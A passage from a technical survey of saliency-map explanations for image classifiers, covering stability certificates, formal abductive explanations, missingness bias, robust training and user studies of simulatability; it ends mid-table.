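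The gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so even a perfectly confident model needs $\lambda \le 1/2$ to certify one added feature, and $\lambda \le 1/6$ to certify three added patches, as in the turtle photograph. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and highlight 49. With $\lambda$ at 1/6, the model would have to recognise the turtle from about eight of the highlighted patches at a time.

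Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their models on masked inputs to prepare them for this, but accuracy still fell as $\lambda$ fell. The drop was worst for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and milder for the vision transformer and for RoBERTa, a language model. The certificates were also conservative. When they searched for harmful additions, the prediction often stayed the same with up to half of the image restored, far more than the formula could guarantee.

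As with Gaussian noise, the proof covers only the averaged model, not the original classifier.

### Certificates from random samples

Jin and colleagues removed the need for smoothing. Their stability certification algorithm draws $N$ masks at random from $\Delta_r(\alpha)$, runs the original model on each and records the share $\hat\tau_r$ that leave the prediction unchanged. It works with any model and any attribution method.

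The sample size depends on how much error one will accept. Let $\varepsilon$ be the allowed error and $\delta$ the allowed chance that the certificate is wrong. For soft stability, a standard inequality for averages gives

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With the margin of error and the failure probability both set to 0.1, the required sample size is $\ln 20 / 0.02$, or about 150. If the prediction stays the same in 95 percent of the samples, we can be 90 percent confident that the true rate is at least 85 percent. The required sample size does not depend on the number of features in the image.

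For hard stability, the test is whether every sample keeps the prediction. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the additions would change it, the chance that $N$ samples miss them all is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Setting this to $\delta$ gives

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

or 22 samples at the same settings. (Jin and colleagues used 150 for both tests.)

They ran the algorithm on 2,000 ImageNet images with three vision models, and on 10,653 tweets with RoBERTa, always highlighting the top quarter of the features. For the vision models, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates. Gradient-based methods did worse but still beat a random choice of patches. This ranking is somewhat expected, since LIME and SHAP compute their scores by blanking out features, which is also how the test works. On the tweets, there was little clear difference between the methods. In one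 photograph, LIME and SHAP highlighted much the same patches but had clearly different stability rates at radius 2, which someone couldn't tell by looking at the two maps.

The sampling certificates also extended to much larger radii than those from multiplicative smoothing, which stop at $1/(2\lambda)$. On the tweets, the multiplicative smoothing certificates were competitive at small radii, but only with $\lambda = 1/8$.

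Mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or more, still generally raised stability rates and lowered accuracy only slightly. Jin and colleagues explain this by writing the model's output as a sum of terms, each present only when a particular group of features is. All $m$ features in a group survive the random deletion with probability $\lambda^m$, so smoothing shrinks the terms for larger groups more. Their theorem is weaker than the experimental result because it shows only that smoothing raises a lower bound on the stability rate, which does not prove that the rate itself rises.

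### What a passed test leaves open

The word "hard" can mislead here. With 49 of 196 patches highlighted, 147 remain. At radius 2, the possible additions are

$$1 + 147 + \frac{147 \times 146}{2} = 10{,}879$$

(The 1 stands for adding nothing.) Hard stability as defined allows no additions that change the prediction, but an explanation that passes the 22-sample test may have up to about 1,088, a tenth of the total. If all 150 samples pass, the limit falls to about 1.5 percent, or roughly 166 additions.

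This may be good enough for accidental changes, but it is much weaker against an adversary, who does not choose at random. Suppose one patch changes the prediction whenever it is revealed. It belongs to 147 of the 10,879 additions, once alone and once with each of the other 146 patches. A 22-sample test would miss it about 74 percent of the time, and a 150-sample test about 13 percent, but the adversary only has to reveal that patch. Seven such patches could coexist without exceeding the 10 percent limit.

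Ordinary readers do not choose patches at random either. Someone who wants more context will probably look next to the highlight, whereas two patches drawn at random usually lie far apart. A grid of 14 by 14 patches has only 364 pairs that share a side, and the certificate would still be valid if every one of those pairs changed the prediction.

At radius 2, a simple remedy is to run the model on all 10,879 additions. This is conclusive and takes fewer runs than random sampling, which would need about 25,000 to catch a single bad addition with 90 percent confidence. But there are more than half a million additions at radius 3 and about 19 million at radius 4. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may not be sufficient in some high-stakes settings.

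Each of these certificates concerns one fixed image and which parts of it the model is given, so none covers a change to the image itself. If an attack like the one by Ghorbani and colleagues moves the highlights, the old and new sets could both pass the test. A defender of this view can reply that both maps would then be true, because each set of patches is enough for the prediction. That is a fair reply, but the clinician still has to choose between the two suggested biopsy sites.

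### Proofs that cover every value

Researchers in automated reasoning have a stricter version of the same idea. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that removing any value from the set would break the guarantee. In one example, a small decision tree predicts whether someone will read or skip an online post. It predicts "reads" for a short post that starts a new thread, has a known author and reaches the person at work. The abductive explanation is that the post is short and the thread is new, because the tree would then predict "reads" whether or not the author is known and wherever the post reaches the person.

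The usual way to find such a set is a greedy search.

1. Start with every feature in the set.
2. Take one feature out, so that its value is free, and ask a verifier whether any combination of values for the free features would change the prediction.
3. If no combination would, leave the feature out for good. If one would, put the feature back.
4. Do the same for each of the other features.

In *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity in Tech Workplaces*, Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026) trained a small neural network on a survey of 1,257 people to predict who seeks mental health treatment from 19 yes-or-no features. For one person whom the network predicted would seek treatment, the search let age, gender and self-employment vary in its first three steps. It then kept family history fixed because letting it vary could change the prediction. The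 search ended with eight features fixed, and the proof shows that the prediction stays the same for all 2,048 combinations of values the other eleven can take.

An explanation like this gives the reader a rule that anyone else with the same eight answers will get the same prediction. The reader can apply the rule without running the model, which is the most direct link in this literature between a guarantee and simulatability. However, the rule is reusable because survey answers recur. Two photographs almost never share the same values at a few hundred pixels, so a reader can rarely reuse such a rule for images.

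One decision can also have several minimal sets. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, describe an applicant to an academic programme who has applied before, comes from a rich hometown, has good grades and work experience, and passed the entrance exam. The classifier admits her, and any one of four sets of three features guarantees that result. A reader who sees only the set containing her grades, hometown and work experience might conclude that the exam was irrelevant, although it appears in the other three. The number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

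All four sets include the rich hometown, so the decision depends on it. Sonna and colleagues used the same reasoning to look for bias and found that every sufficient set included gender in 393 of their 1,257 cases (31 percent).

A regulator could use this check on a vendor's model. Slack and colleagues fooled LIME and SHAP with a model that makes fair decisions only on unrealistic records, but that trick should not work on a verifier with access to the actual network. If changing a person's gender alone would change the decision, every sufficient set must include gender, however the model behaves on other records. This is the only guarantee considered so far that holds when a model is built to deceive auditors.

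### The cost on image networks

The main difficulty is the verifier's run time. Checking a property of a neural network over a whole range of inputs is NP-hard in general, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Verifiers have improved quickly, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes, but the greedy search has to call one for every feature.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the search to images and made it feasible by limiting how much the values of the unhighlighted pixels may change. On images of handwritten digits, the limit was 5 percent of the pixel range, and the highlighted sets averaged 181 of the 784 pixels and took about three minutes each to find. On traffic signs, the limit was 0.5 percent, and the sets averaged 357 pixels and took about 14 minutes each.

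Half a percent of the range is a little more than one of the 256 levels, so the proof guarantees only that tiny changes to the background of the traffic sign will not alter the prediction. A reader who hears that the highlighted pixels are "enough" will imagine a much stronger guarantee.

The more robust the model is to changes within the limit, the fewer pixels this method highlights. For one handwritten zero, the prediction survived any change of up to 1 percent to every pixel, so at that limit no pixel needs highlighting and the explanation is empty. Wu and colleagues suggest colouring the pixels by the largest limit at which each one becomes irrelevant and letting the user choose.

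The size of the set also depends on the order in which the search visits the pixels. When Wu and colleagues went from the least to the most influential pixel, the sets for digits averaged 181 pixels, compared with 294 in random order. Each set is minimal in the sense that no single pixel can be removed without losing the guarantee, but a much smaller set may exist.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. They merge neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, whose outputs are ranges that contain the original network's outputs. If a set of pixels is sufficient for the smaller network, it is also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network can't establish whether a set is sufficient, they split some of the merged neurons and try again. The set sizes in this table are averages at a time limit of 100 seconds for digits,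 1,000 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) and 10,000 for traffic signs. The times are averages for complete searches.

| Images | Pixels in set, ordinary search | Pixels in set, merged neurons | Full search, ordinary | Full search, merged neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 409 | 204 | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 449 | 308 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs | 502 | 231 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

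Even the faster search took almost three hours for each traffic sign. The more recent method in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) can handle larger networks, with tens of millions of parameters, but it takes around an hour per image and the network must have been trained to be easy to verify. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that VeriX failed on most image tasks when the hidden layers had 200 neurons each, though it did well on medical tables. A pixel-by-pixel search on an ImageNet photograph would need 50,176 calls to the verifier.

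People still use proofs because methods that need less computation often return sets that aren't sufficient. Anchors and SIS, two popular methods, look for sufficient sets by sampling. When Bassan and colleagues checked the results with a verifier, the share of sets that were sufficient varied with the images, but it was at most 25 percent for Anchors and 22 percent for SIS. On CIFAR-10, it was 3 percent for Anchors and zero for SIS.

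Neither Wu and colleagues nor Bassan and colleagues measured whether people do better with a provably sufficient set. Both judged their sets by size and computing time. Bassan and colleagues say the field commonly assumes that smaller explanations are easier to interpret, but this may not hold for images. The VeriX explanation of a handwritten "2" includes scattered pixels from the black background, because white ink there could have turned the digit into a "0" or a "3". Including those pixels is faithful to the model, but it may baffle a reader who expects the highlights to trace the digit.

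### Whether masked images are a fair test

Multiplicative smoothing and the sampling algorithm both rely on how the model responds to images that are mostly black. Ordinary training data contains few such images, if any. The model labels the full turtle photograph correctly, and answers "coral reef" only when everything except the three highlighted patches is blacked out. This error could mean that the highlighted patches are weak evidence for a turtle, or just that the model handles black squares badly.

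Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that masking irrelevant features can make a correct prediction wrong. A vision transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but predicted "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Across many scans, masking systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when the masks avoided the central patches where tumours were most likely to be. Researchers call this missingness bias, and they measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs.

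This bias can give a poor explanation a high stability rate. Suppose a model predicts "healthy" for any scan that is mostly black. Whichever patches are highlighted, adding a few more will not change the prediction, so the stability rate is 100 percent. If the model's diagnosis for the full scan is "tumour", a consistency check will expose the problem. If the diagnosis is "healthy", the explanation passes both tests, but so would a random selection of patches. The certificate is then valid but does not show why the model made its prediction.

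Abductive explanations avoid black patches but can still depend on unrealistic images. If the other pixels may take any value, the verifier must cover images of pure static, and one such image that changes the prediction is enough to keep a pixel in the set. If those pixels may change by only half a percent, the images stay realistic but the guarantee is weak. A more natural test would replace the other pixels with plausible content, such as healthy tissue or a different background. Some attribution methods do this with a second, generative model, but Sridhar and colleagues warn that such replacements are complex and can introduce artefacts.

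Their own remedy leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its output scores $z$ with a simple formula, $Wz + b$, fitted so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the clean one. On brain scans, this improved LIME and SHAP on a standard measure of whether the top-ranked features are enough to maintain the prediction. The correction removes the overall tilt towards "healthy", but it cannot establish what the model would predict from the visible tissue alone, because the fitting target stays the same even when the mask has hidden the tumour.

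Fine-tuning on masked images, as Xue and colleagues did, deals with the problem more directly, because the model then learns from images like those in the test. Jin and colleagues suggest that transformers tolerate masking better because their training often includes it. But fine-tuning produces a different model, and the guarantee applies only to that one. The hospital would have to use the retrained classifier for its diagnoses and accept any loss of accuracy.

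## The view that robust training makes saliency maps readable

A hospital that has to retrain its classifier to get a guarantee could choose a kind of training that also makes the saliency maps easier to read. Some researchers think most of the effort should go into such training. In their view, an unstable, speckled gradient map often accurately reflects an erratic model, and averaging or rounding the map afterwards makes it look better without changing the model. They would train a less erratic model and then use the plain gradient to explain it.

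### The case for repairing the model

The best evidence that noisy maps can be accurate comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that image datasets contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot see and a tiny change to the image can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a visible tail or ear over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

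To test this, they added an invisible perturbation to each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network put it in a different class, then relabeled the image with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat", and to a person the labels looked wrong. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. When they had chosen the new labels at random, the network got 63.3 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

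In a harder version, every image of one class got the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible shapes would, for example, label every dog a cat. The network trained on these images still classified 43.7 percent of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 percent for a network trained on the original data. Learning the visible shapes could only have lowered its accuracy, so the invisible patterns must carry real information about the class.

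If a network uses such patterns, a faithful map has to show them, and they will look like speckle to a person. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that methods which tidy a map to match human expectations hide features the network relied on. As long as the network relies on those features, no map can be both faithful and meaningful to people, so getting both requires changing the training. The experiment makes it more credible that the speckle Smilkov and colleagues smoothed away came partly from pixels the network used. But it did not examine saliency maps, so it cannot show how much of the speckle in any given map comes from such pixels.

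### Curvature and the stability of a map

How far a gradient map can move depends on how sharply the model's output curves. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive the limit for a model with a single layer:

$$f(x) = H(w^\top x)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $H$ is a smooth activation function. The gradient map is $H'(w^\top x)\,w$. Write $s = w^\top x$ for the original input and $s' = w^\top x'$ for the changed one. The two maps then differ by

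$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| = |H'(s') - H'(s)|\,\|w\|$$

By the mean value theorem, the difference between the two slopes is at most the largest second derivative of $H$ times $|s' - s|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|s' - s|$ is at most $\|w\|\,\|x' - x\|$. Putting these together gives

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x' - x\|$$

This is the Lipschitz condition for a stable map, with $\lambda = \sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2$.

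Suppose $H$ is the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Its slope never exceeds 0.25 and its second derivative never exceeds about 0.096. If $\|w\| = 10$ and the input changes by 0.1, the map can change by at most

$$0.096 \times 10^2 \times 0.1 \approx 0.96$$

The map's length is at most $0.25 \times 10 = 2.5$, so the bound on its change is well over a third of its maximum length. The bound is nearly exact here, since the largest change that can occur is about 0.92. Halving the weights cuts the bound to 0.24 and the maximum length to 1.25, so the bound falls to about a fifth of the maximum length.

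The one-layer model, however, leaves out the most worrying kind of instability, in which highlights move from the tumour to the background. Its gradient map is always a multiple of $w$, so all the pixels brighten or fade together, their ranking never changes, and the top-k intersection is always 100 percent. Highlights can move only in a network with more layers, where the weights that affect the gradient can differ from one input to another.

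Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) had already derived a similar limit for deep networks in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. They measured curvature by the size of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the output. If that size never exceeds $H^*$, the map changes between two inputs by at most $H^*$ times the length of the path connecting them. For fully connected networks, they showed that $H^*$ depends on the sizes of the weights in each layer and on how sharply the activation function bends.

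This suggests three changes to training. The first is weight decay, which penalises large weights. The second replaces ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it. The third adds the size of the Hessian to the quantity that training minimises. On CIFAR-10, networks trained in these ways had maps that changed less under random noise, and combining the methods worked best. But the limit on $H^*$ multiplies together the weight sizes of all the layers, so in a deep network it can easily become too large to be a useful certificate. It is therefore more useful for guiding training than for assuring clinicians that a map is robust.

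### Training for stable attributions

The first researchers to train networks for stable maps added a penalty aimed at the maps themselves. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, used Integrated Gradients, with the original image $x$ as the baseline and a slightly changed image $x'$ as the input. They applied it to the loss $\ell$, the number that measures the network's error on an image, so each pixel's score is its contribution to the change in that error. Training minimises the average over all images of

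$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{x'} \|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')\|_1$$

where $x'$ ranges over all images within a small distance of $x$, the weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the scores.

Without the absolute values, the scores would add up to the change in loss, and with $\lambda = 1$ the formula would reduce to the highest loss an attacker can cause, which is what adversarial training minimises. If one pixel scores +5 and another −5, their effects on the loss cancel, so adversarial training does not penalise them, whereas the penalty of Chen and colleagues counts them as 10. Adversarial training therefore controls attributions only weakly.

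On photographs of flowers, only 8.1 percent of the top 1,000 pixels in an ordinary network's maps stayed in the top 1,000 after an attack. Adversarial training raised this to 55.9 percent but lowered accuracy from 86.8 to 83.8 percent. The better of two versions of the new penalty raised it to 66.3 percent, with accuracy at 82.4 percent. But the penalty was hard to minimise. On handwritten digits, it was still between 10 and 20 when training stopped, while the loss was about 1. Chen and colleagues found that training became less stable in deeper networks, probably because the method needs second derivatives.

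Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, train the gradient map to resemble the image. Their reasoning is that if the map of every nearby image closely resembles that image, the maps must also resemble one another. In symbols, with $g$ for the map and $\epsilon$ for the largest change allowed,

$$\max_{\delta}\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \le 2\max_{\delta}\|g(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\| + \epsilon$$

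On CIFAR-10, the top-k intersection under attack was 40 percent for an ordinary network, 69 percent with adversarial training and 93 percent with the new method. Accuracy was 95.3, 87.3 and 89.8 percent, respectively.

This method directly rewards gradients that look plausible. A gradient that copies the photograph is stable and attractive, but it may show little about which parts of it affected the prediction. Singh and colleagues partly guard against this by also training the gradient for the runner-up class not to resemble the image. *FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) shows that both penalties are special cases of one general objective. It also points out that black pixels do not count towards the resemblance, whatever their gradient, because their value is zero. Such pixels could make up much of an X-ray.

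### Adversarial training and smoother features

More recent work relies mainly on adversarial training, which needs no second derivatives. Its effect on map stability varies. Levine and colleagues found almost no benefit on handwritten digits, and Singh and colleagues found that it lowered the top-k intersection from 60 to 40 percent on photographs of house numbers. It more consistently makes maps sparser, meaning that fewer pixels have high scores, and there is now a good explanation for this effect.

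In the usual version, an attacker may move every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. To a first approximation, the most damaging move is to push each pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, which raises it by

$$\epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Training against this attacker therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradients. Statisticians use the same kind of penalty to push a model's less important coefficients to zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Their proof applies to a close variant of adversarial training, in the limit of unlimited data and neurons and a vanishing $\epsilon$.

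If the attacker is instead limited in the overall length of the change, training penalises the length of the gradient, and this penalty does not favour zeros. Lunk and colleagues found that training against this attacker did not make the maps sparser. So the sparsity comes partly from the researcher's choice of attacker, and a sparse map does not by itself show that the network has found the right pixels.

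Bhusal and colleagues add a step they call feature-map smoothing. A feature map is the grid of values that a layer computes from the image. Their block blurs it with a Gaussian filter three cells wide, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights and adds the result to the original:

$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

They insert the block near the start of the network and use adversarial training as before. The block is meant to damp fine fluctuations in the features before these reach the gradient. Unlike SmoothGrad, which averages maps of a finished network, the block is part of the network that makes the prediction, so the plain gradient describes the same model that produced the diagnosis.

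### The automated scores

Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training and adversarial training with smoothing on three image collections: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easy classes from ImageNet). They calculated the map scores on 1,000 test images from each collection and asked 65 people to rate some of the maps. The table gives their results for plain gradient maps.

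| Images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity | Output-side instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | With smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | With smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
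| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | With smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Sparsity here means the Gini index of the pixel scores, which is 0 when all pixels have the same score and close to 1 when only one pixel has a nonzero score. Adversarial training raised sparsity considerably on the two datasets of small images but hardly at all on ImageNette.

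They also measured input-side stability by adding random noise that did not change the prediction and comparing the maps before and after. The ordinary networks did worst on all three datasets. Adversarial training made the maps more similar, and smoothing improved the similarity further, most of all on ImageNette. This is good evidence for stability under accidental noise, but it doesn't show how stable the maps would be if someone deliberately tried to move the highlights.

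Output-side instability compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output scores. For nearby images with the same prediction, it takes the largest value of

$$\frac{\text{relative change in the map}}{\text{change in the output scores}}$$

so a lower number is better. Adversarial training made it worse on every collection. Smoothing with the Gaussian filter recovered some of the loss, but the ordinary network still had the best score on all three collections. (Other filters sometimes did better. On ImageNette, a simple averaging filter brought the figure down to 2.52.)

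It is unclear how much this result counts against adversarial training. A robust network's output scores move less when the image changes, which makes the denominator smaller. The numerator divides each pixel's change in saliency by its original saliency, so a sparse map, with many values near zero, can show a huge relative change while looking almost the same. Both effects would raise the figure even if the highlights stayed in place, and Bhusal and colleagues did not separate them from real instability.

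The results on ImageNette, the collection most like real photographs, are the most troubling for this view. The ordinary network misclassified 3.7 percent of the images, the adversarially trained one 29.2 percent and the smoothed one 33.4 percent. Accuracy under attack rose only to 12 or 13 percent, while guessing among the ten classes would give 10 percent. With results like these, the hospital would get eight or nine times as many errors, little protection against attack and almost no extra sparsity.

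The choice of test images also hides part of the downside of retraining. Bhusal and colleagues scored the maps only on images that all three networks classified correctly, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out every image that the retrained networks got wrong. A clinician hoping to use the maps to catch a misdiagnosis would want to know how they look on those images.

### Why the gradients of robust models look meaningful

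The highlights on robust models tend to follow the outline of a bird or a dog, which sparsity and stability do not explain. Researchers call gradients that do this perceptually aligned. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation based on which changes to an image are realistic.

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Realistic images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. From a photograph of a dog, some small changes stay on the surface, such as a slightly longer ear, and others leave it, such as a sprinkling of noise. One can split the gradient into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ that runs along the surface and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. When one adds a little random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the output changes by about $g \cdot u$, where $u$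 is the noise, and the average squared change is $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. If one keeps only the part of the noise that leaves the surface, it is $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

This is also the share of the squared gradient that points away from realistic images. So a network ignores unrealistic changes exactly when its gradient consists almost entirely of realistic ones.

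Robust training seems to produce such networks even though its penalties apply equally in all directions. Srinivas and colleagues explain this using a penalty on the size of the gradient, which splits into an on-surface part, $\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2$, and an off-surface part, $\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. Reducing the on-surface part lowers accuracy because it makes it harder for the network to tell a dog from a cat. Reducing the off-surface part doesn't lower accuracy, because the training images all lie on the surface. Training therefore removes the off-surface part first. They acknowledge that this argument is not a proof.

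They tested it by training networks on CIFAR-10 to increasing levels of robustness. To judge how natural the gradients looked, they compared the gradients with the output of a diffusion model, a generative network that can estimate which changes would make an image more typical of its class. The results fell into three regimes.

- **Weak robustness.** The network is accurate but reacts strongly to unrealistic changes, and its gradient looks like noise.
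- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** The network is still accurate but mostly ignores unrealistic changes. Its gradient looks most natural here. (The name refers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best that anyone could build from the data.)
- **Excessive robustness.** The network also starts to ignore realistic changes, including those that distinguish the classes. Accuracy drops steeply and the gradient looks less natural again.

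This pattern appeared with three different kinds of robust training, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the details of adversarial training. The pattern also means that more robustness doesn't always give a more readable map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports similarly focused gradients in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change faster than their input. The ImageNette networks don't clearly belong to any regime, because they lost a lot of accuracy and gained little robustness.

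On this account, saliency maps can help engineers detect shortcuts. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier highlights only the parts of an image that carry information about the class. If most of the cancer X-rays in a hospital's collection have a watermark, the watermark carries such information, so even an ideal classifier would use it and a good map would highlight it clearly. But if almost everything in the image is related to the class, even an ideal gradient will highlight almost everything.

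A natural-looking gradient is also weaker evidence of human-like vision than it may seem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main patterns of variation among natural images with those among the inputs that a network recognises. The match was no better than chance for ordinary networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones.

Recognisable gradients may also put patients' privacy at risk. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines attacks that use a model to reconstruct the kind of images it was trained on. The gradients the attacker obtained from more robust models generally had more recognisable structure, which may help explain why those models leak more.

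### Whether the map explains the right model

The main objection to this approach also applies to fine-tuning on masked images. The readable map may be perfectly faithful to the retrained network, but it does not explain the old one. If the hospital keeps using the old classifier for diagnoses and uses the new one only for maps, the clinician will see an explanation of the new classifier's decision, not of the diagnosis. If the hospital switches to the new classifier for both, the maps will be clearer but the diagnoses may be worse.

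One argument for the hospital switching to robust training is that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. The most relevant evidence is in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020), by Han, Nebelung and colleagues. They trained networks on chest X-rays, knee MRI scans and CT scans of lungs. Plain adversarial training reduced diagnostic performance much more on the MRI and CT collections, which had about 900 scans each, than on the 191,027 X-rays. They then gave each network two sets of batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network, and used one set for real images and the other for perturbed ones. These networks showed no significant difference in performance from ordinary ones. The X-ray result also held on 22,433 images from another institution.

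Six radiologists rated how well the maps pointed to the disease, on a scale from 0 to 5. For X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the ordinary network, 2.20 with adversarial training and 2.69 with the two sets of layers. That is a large improvement, but the highest average is only just above the middle of the scale, and the ratings measure the radiologists' opinion of the maps, not their diagnoses.

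The two sets of layers complicate the reply. Han and colleagues found that the set for real images produced internal features much like those of an ordinary network, while the other set produced features typical of a robust network. The network can run with either set. If a hospital makes its diagnoses with one and draws its maps with the other, the original objection applies again.

Robust training with a small $\epsilon$ may also help. Lunk and colleagues found that it gave networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet sparser gradients while keeping them about as accurate as ordinary ones. This makes the accuracy losses on ImageNette seem less inevitable. Bhusal and colleagues also used a small $\epsilon$ on ImageNette, 1/255, so something else in their training may have caused the losses.

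Ilyas and colleagues give reasons to expect that robust training will reduce accuracy on some tasks but not on others. For some tasks, many classifiers are perfectly accurate, and robust training selects one that is also robust. For others, the patterns people can't see contain information that the visible ones don't, and a network that stops using them will make more mistakes. For example, a texture too faint for any radiologist to see might be a real sign of disease. A hospital would then have to choose between a better diagnosis with an unreadable map and a worse diagnosis with a readable one.

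Robust retraining does not help a regulator investigating a classifier that is already in use, because the more readable saliency maps would describe the retrained classifier, not the one that made the decisions under investigation.

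## The view that usefulness can only be shown with people

Some researchers think a hospital should start by testing experimentally whether its clinicians diagnose any better with saliency maps than without them. Without that experiment, it could certify the maps, prove that the highlighted patches are enough for each diagnosis, and retrain its classifier until the highlights follow the outline of the tumour, and still not know whether the maps help its clinicians.

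The main argument for this view is that an explanation exists to help someone do something. Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and a co-author complain in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that designers build explanation methods to describe how a model turns inputs into outputs, with little thought for how anyone will use the description. The position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) similarly complains that people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them.

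Automated scores for stability or faithfulness would still be valuable if they predicted which maps help people, but so far they mostly have not. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed experiments with saliency maps and found that scores for fidelity to the model, and for overlap with the regions people consider important, typically did not match how well people performed. People's opinions of the maps are not a safe substitute, because people often like maps that do not improve their performance.

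Few researchers run the experiments this view calls for, as Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed a test of simulatability. They reasoned that someone who has understood a classifier should be able to predict its answers on new images. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of 723 after screening. Each person went through these steps:

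1. Study five images, each with the model's answer and, in most groups, a saliency map.
2. Predict the model's answer on seven new images, without any maps.
3. Repeat both steps twice with other images.

Hiding the maps in step 2 is important because a map can give away the answer. If a method highlighted the left half of the image for "wolf" and the right half for "husky", people who could see the maps would score perfectly without learning anything about how the model decides.

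The measure of usefulness compares people who studied with maps to people who studied without them:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer on a new image, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the guess of a person who studied $K$ images with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the guess of a person who studied the same images without maps. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference. Colin and colleagues combine the values from the three rounds into a single Utility score, which is close to the ratio of the average accuracies. The score does not depend on the image's correct label, since the aim is to predict the model's answer even when it is wrong.

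One group received control maps, which mark the parts of an image that catch the eye, regardless of the classifier. If these had helped as much as real maps, the benefit could have come just from people paying more attention to images with colours on them.

In the first of three tasks, the classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and people had to discover this bias. They couldn't succeed by recognising the animals, because the model was wrong on half of the images. In the second, the classifier distinguished two plant families by details of their leaves that a layperson would not know to look for. In the third, a standard ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and people had to work out when it would do so.

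| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
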